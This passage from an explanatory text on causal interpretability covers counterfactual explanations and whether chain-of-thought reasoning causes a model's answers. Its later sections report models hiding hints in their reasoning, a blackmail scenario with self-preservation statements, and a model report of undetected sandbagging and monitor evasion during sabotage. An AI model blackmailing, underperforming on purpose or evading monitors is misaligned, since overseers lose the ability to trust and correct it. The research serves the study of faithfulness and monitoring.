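Testing combinations would find them, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Mueller suggests building up groups step by step and using more varied inputs, some of which may activate only one of the neurons. He also recommends activating parts that are inactive. This works in the example, where activating either neuron when both are off raises b from 0.05 to 0.95. But activating one neuron at a time would miss two neurons that have an effect only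 together. Removal would find those, so researchers need both tests.

Pre-emption is easier to handle because once researchers know the main part, they can remove it and see what else starts to matter. Gong and colleagues' method for finding backup heads uses this idea.

Mueller says that researchers had found pre-emption in large language models, but had not yet found several parts that were each fully sufficient to produce the output at the same time. The effects of several parts usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect. When he wrote, therefore, nobody knew how many causes the usual methods miss.

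He also warns that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depended on ducking, and his ducking depended on the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Researchers who keep only the parts of a network that affect its final output may leave out what produced an important intermediate step.

Mueller found an example in how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. An earlier study had identified a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but the study's graph had no arrows leading into that feature. When Mueller looked for causes of that feature instead of causes of the model's answer, he found earlier features that detected single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

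### "If your income had been higher"

In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals such as "if your income had been higher, the bank would have granted the loan". They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

Their method looks for the smallest change to an applicant's data x that gives the desired output y′. It chooses the new data x′ to make

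λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible, where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two sets of data. A large λ forces the output close to y′. The distance adds up the changes to all features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies, so that changes in age and income are comparable.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, asks whether counterfactual explanations identify causes in Woodward's sense. In one of his examples, a model refuses a loan to Sara, who has an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000. It would have approved the loan if either amount had been 4,000 higher. Each change is an intervention on one input that alters the output while the other inputs stay fixed, so income and savings are both causes of the refusal. Baron argues that if an explanation changes several features at once, the group is a cause. He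 concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some genuine causal information.

Counterfactual explanations may leave out a cause, because a method that looks for the smallest change can ignore a cause that would require a larger one. In another of Baron's examples, Alex suspects that a bank refused him a loan because of his race. If the bank's distance measure always treats a change of race as large, race will never appear in the explanation, even if changing it would have reversed the decision. This is a serious weakness for someone who wants to contest a decision.

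Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists, one listing every cause and the other listing changes they could realistically make. Compiling the first list may require testing very many combinations, and he admits that someone would have to show that this is feasible.

Baron's test for groups also needs a restriction. If raising Sara's income is enough, raising her income and changing her suburb is also enough. As he states the test, her suburb would count as part of a cause even if the model doesn't use it. Halpern and Pearl's third condition removes such irrelevant features.

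Redundant reasons cause a different problem. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who earns less than $50,000 or owes more than $150,000, and an applicant earns $40,000 and owes $200,000. "If your income had been higher, we would have granted the loan" is false, and so is the matching statement about debt. The smallest change that would get the loan approved alters both, and under Halpern's newer definition, too, the low income and the high debt together caused the refusal. A bank that reports only single-feature changes would have no change to report to this applicant.

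Baron studies the causes of the model's output, so his graph is the computation graph. He says a 2022 paper by Sander Beckers applies definitions of causation mainly to the real-world systems that models represent. The two approaches can give the same applicant different answers because, as in the earlier loan example, a real raise may also increase her savings.

People may not find the smallest change the most helpful. Baron cites psychological research in which users preferred to hear about a typical successful case.

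### Letting the past differ

All these counterfactuals assume that a change has no effect on anything earlier. On this assumption, if the barometer had read normal today, the pressure would still have been low and the storm would still have come. But someone might reasonably say that if the barometer had read normal, the pressure must have been normal, so there would have been no storm. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. It keeps the causal laws fixed and allows earlier conditions to differ.

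Sara's case allows a backtracking interpretation too. "If your income had been higher" might mean that she would have had a different education and career, and perhaps a different address. In a neural network, "if this activation had been different" might mean that the prompt would have been different, since the prompt determines every activation. Unlike many interventions, this interpretation involves only states that the network can reach by itself, but it doesn't separate the activation's effect from the effects of everything else a different prompt would have changed.

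Halpern and Pass cite work by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, who argue that people use backtracking when they judge causes. Standard causal models exclude backtracking, so Halpern and Pass restate the newer definition of cause without requiring a causal model. A is a cause of B if both are true, there is some true fact C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true, and A is minimal. The restated definition applies wherever we have a way of deciding which counterfactuals are true. It also covers causes that the causal-model version can't express, such as a person's beliefs or a statement containing "or". In causal models, the two versions agree if A, B and C are limited to simple statements about the values of variables.

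The greater generality causes a problem if we allow backtracking counterfactuals. The low barometer reading then meets the second condition for being a cause of the storm, because a normal reading would have meant normal pressure and no storm. The direction of causation in the definition comes from the counterfactuals we supply, so backtracking ones bring back the problem of the flagpole and its shadow.

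## Does written reasoning cause the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked whether a storm is coming, a model might write "The barometer reads low, so the pressure is probably low, and low pressure usually brings storms", and then answer "yes". This text, called a chain of thought, explains the answer only if writing something different could have changed the answer. Otherwise, the text at best describes a good argument.

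### The question, the text and the answer

The causal graph has three variables: the question, the written reasoning, and the answer. The question affects the answer both directly and through the written reasoning.

If there were no direct arrow from the question to the answer, the question could affect the answer only through the text, so the text would screen off the question from the answer. If there were no arrow from the text to the answer, the text would be like the barometer reading, which predicts the storm without affecting it. With all three arrows, the text is one cause among others, and its importance can vary from question to question. A transformer can read both the question and the text when it produces its answer, so its design allows the question to affect the answer both directly and through the text.

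The graph may seem to need a loop, because the model writes the text and then reads it. The loop disappears if we give each token its own variable. With q for the question, tₖ for the k-th token and uₖ for the sampler's random draw,

tₖ = g(q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, uₖ)

so each token depends only on earlier ones. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" adds to the text but doesn't alter the earlier mistake.

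### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

An obvious way to test this is to keep the question the same and change the written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in four ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table lists their tests, followed by three that change the question or mix written reasoning from different questions.

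| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cut off the text and ask for an answer | total effect of the missing sentences |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | total effect of one sentence, including through later sentences |
| Reword the text | effect of the wording, with the meaning fixed |
| Replace the text with dots | effect of the content, as opposed to the length |
| Add a hint to the question | total effect of the hint |
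| Add the hint but keep the old text | direct effect of the hint |
| Keep the old question but use the text written with the hint | indirect effect of the hint |

The text changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. It also raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28 to 43 per cent. But a model's answers can depend on the text without becoming much more accurate. A set of logic questions showed the second-highest dependence in the truncation test, although the text raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

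In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the model's written reasoning, it went on to calculate 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. So the written reasoning affected the answer, but the model didn't give the answer that the altered reasoning implied.

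Replacing the written reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy over having no reasoning text, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. However, accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the larger model did. They suspected that the larger model could often answer without the written reasoning. These models predate the training methods behind today's reasoning models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

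Another weakness of truncation is that it gives the text an unusual format, which may itself affect the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene. Removing the reasoning entirely made the base model intervene almost every time. Compared with neutral filler, keeping the first half of the reasoning still moved decisions modestly towards those made with the full text.

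### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers also add a hint to the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the answer changes to A, the hint had a total effect on it. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. This check isn't an intervention, so it can't show whether the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning or by another path.

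Lanham and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind by Miles Turpin and colleagues, also from 2023. The prompts included worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them and didn't mention the examples.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) cites a rate of 39 per cent from the same study.

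Young's own study covers 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint. These models write a thinking text and then a separate reply to the user. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the final answer matched the hint. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

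Someone who reads only the reply misses much of what the thinking text contains. But a keyword can appear for unrelated reasons, and a model may mention a hint without stating that it relied on it. Young also counts a case as influenced whenever the answer matches the hint instead of the correct answer, which may include mistakes the model would have made anyway.

The method used to detect disclosure can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of model does. In the companion study *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model acting as judge found that 53.9 per cent of texts disclosed hints that appealed to an authority. An automated pipeline put the figure for the same kind of hint at 97.3 per cent. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how disclosure was defined.

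### A hint that works through the text

A text that omits a hint may still carry the hint's influence. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is as follows:

| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Question with the hint | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.70. Adding the hint but keeping the old text gives a direct effect of 0.20, and changing only the text gives an indirect effect of 0.30. As in the ship's captain example, these effects don't add up to the total.

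*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) had already treated reasoning as the intermediate variable in this kind of analysis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied the analysis to reasoning texts that didn't mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was reliably different from zero for three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the prompt's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested answer.

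They conclude that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful. That seems right, but their test of whether more attempts would reveal the hint is less reassuring. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model, at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor close to 90 per cent of the time. We would expect about the same result if each text independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, and someone reading only one text would then usually see no mention.

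Their automated judge was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it marked only 31 per cent of all the texts that mentioned the hint. They repeated two other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had worked and, for each, selected by hand a text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the text, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations after each sentence. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single decisive sentence. In their full collection, the word "Wait", which often signals that the model is reconsidering, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had received a hint.

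Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They have strong evidence that the text affects the answer. But a text that was written without a hint and ended in the same wrong answer might also push the model towards it, so the copied texts don't show how much of the effect came from the hint.

If the hint works this way, the written argument can be a cause of the answer. We can then learn from it which considerations led to the answer, but not why the model wrote those down instead of others.

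### Which sentences matter

The sampler lets us study single sentences without writing replacements. If we keep the question and all earlier sentences fixed, only new random draws determine which sentence comes next. Rule 2 of the do-calculus then lets us treat a sentence the model happened to write as if we had forced it to write that sentence. This works only for sentences the model would sometimes write at that point.

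Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this approach on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations starting just before it and kept those in which the next sentence had a different meaning. They then measured

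importance = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

Sentences that made plans or expressed doubts about earlier steps mattered most. Calculations had ranked highest when the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence. That method misses any effect a sentence has through later sentences, which is mainly how plans affect the answer.

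In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It began with the tempting answer of 20, four for each base-16 digit. The thirteenth sentence of its reasoning was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer of 19. That plan greatly raised the chance of a correct answer, but forcing the model to answer right after it didn't reveal this effect, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

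Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention from later tokens to a chosen sentence, to isolate its direct effects. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different effects. Blocking attention may also put the network in an unnatural state.

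Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail and write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". They deleted sentences and resampled the reasoning, repeating this until the deleted idea no longer returned, because a model may restate it later. Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

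This suggests that writing down the stated reason had little effect. But it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because a motive could affect both the plan and the decision inside the network without appearing in the text. The method also selects continuations partly by what the model writes later, so it isn't a pure intervention on one sentence.

When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the effects were close to zero. Replacement sentences that the model had written itself in the same context had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Experiments that insert artificial mistakes may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

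Handwritten text can sometimes have a strong effect, however. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Einstein" before models listed great scientists. Across 50 similar requests, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item 99.7 per cent of the time normally, and 26.4 per cent of the time after an inserted thought expressing hatred of humans. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the model's explanations disclosed that thought in only 5.1 per cent of cases. These explanations were written after the answers, so they can't have caused them.

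### A step in the text and a step in the network

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether altering a stated step changes the answer in a predicted way. The models followed chains of two to six invented facts and named the result of each step. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with one fact changed, then copied the activations for the resulting step into the original run. If the model used that step, its final answer should change to the one that follows from the changed fact.

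For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9 per cent of cases when the transfer was at layer 8, compared with 11.3 per cent for transfers to random positions. Editing the step in the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of transfers fell from 68.4 per cent with two facts to 29.7 per cent with six, although only 120 of its 250 runs were usable.

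Text editing is more direct than a transfer at layer 8 as a test of whether the written step affects the answer. The edit changes the word for every layer, whereas the transfer leaves the original word in place for the earlier layers, where later tokens can still read it. This is a reason to doubt Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's conclusion that text editing overstates how far the model uses its stated steps.

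The network may also settle on an answer before the text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the activations of two large models well before a monitor could infer it from the text, especially on easy factual questions. The network won't necessarily use an answer that can be read from its activations. But stopping the models early, when a probe indicated that they had settled, saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the easy questions and up to 30 per cent on harder science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on the easy questions therefore seems to have been unnecessary for answering them correctly.

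### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

Developers read a model's written reasoning to look for misbehaviour, and call the model monitorable if this works well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026 stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quotes the accompanying model card as reporting "a substantial decrease".

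In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes evade monitors while carrying out sabotage. These findings came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI reported no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and said that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

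Monitorability can fall without a fall in the text's effect on the answer. A model could depend heavily on its text and still not state its purpose there. It could also describe its purpose accurately in text it never uses, which would help a monitor but not explain the action.

Changes in a network's design could strengthen the direct path. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Such a network still has no causal cycles when its loops are unrolled, but it can perform more steps between tokens that don't appear in the written reasoning.

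### The effect of the words and the effect of their meaning

Even when the text affects the answer, this may not be because of what its words mean to a reader. In the storm example, we could reword the text, change "low" to "normal" and adjust the argument to match, or replace everything with dots. Ideally, the results would be as follows:

| What the answer depends on | Reword the text | Change "low" to "normal" | Replace with dots |
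|---|---|---|---|
| meaning of the text | answer stays | answer changes to match | answer may change |
| code in the wording | answer may change | answer need not match | answer may change |
| extra computation while writing | answer stays | answer stays | answer stays |
| question alone | answer stays | answer stays | answer stays |

Removing the text could distinguish the last two rows, since it also removes the extra computation. No single test can establish that meaning matters. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) combines two kinds of edit to arithmetic tasks. One changes an intermediate value and therefore the correct answer, while the other preserves the meaning and should not change the answer. Combining these two kinds of edit would also be useful when editing reasoning text.

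An unchanged answer is still ambiguous if the question contains the original reading. The answer may not depend on the written reasoning, or the model may have used the question to correct the altered reading. We can check by changing the reading in the question as well.

Written reasoning can also give a sound reason that played no part in the answer. *RFEval* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the reasoning and answer are consistent and whether changing the reasoning has an effect. Suppose the question reports a low barometer reading and storm clouds, and the model answers "yes" after citing only the barometer. If the model relied on the clouds alone, changing the barometer reading in both the question and the written reasoning won't affect the answer, but removing the clouds from the question will, even if the barometer reading and the written reasoning stay the same.

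If the barometer reading and the clouds would each have been enough to produce the answer, as with the two detectors behind the storm alert, we have to remove the clouds before testing whether the answer depends on the reading.
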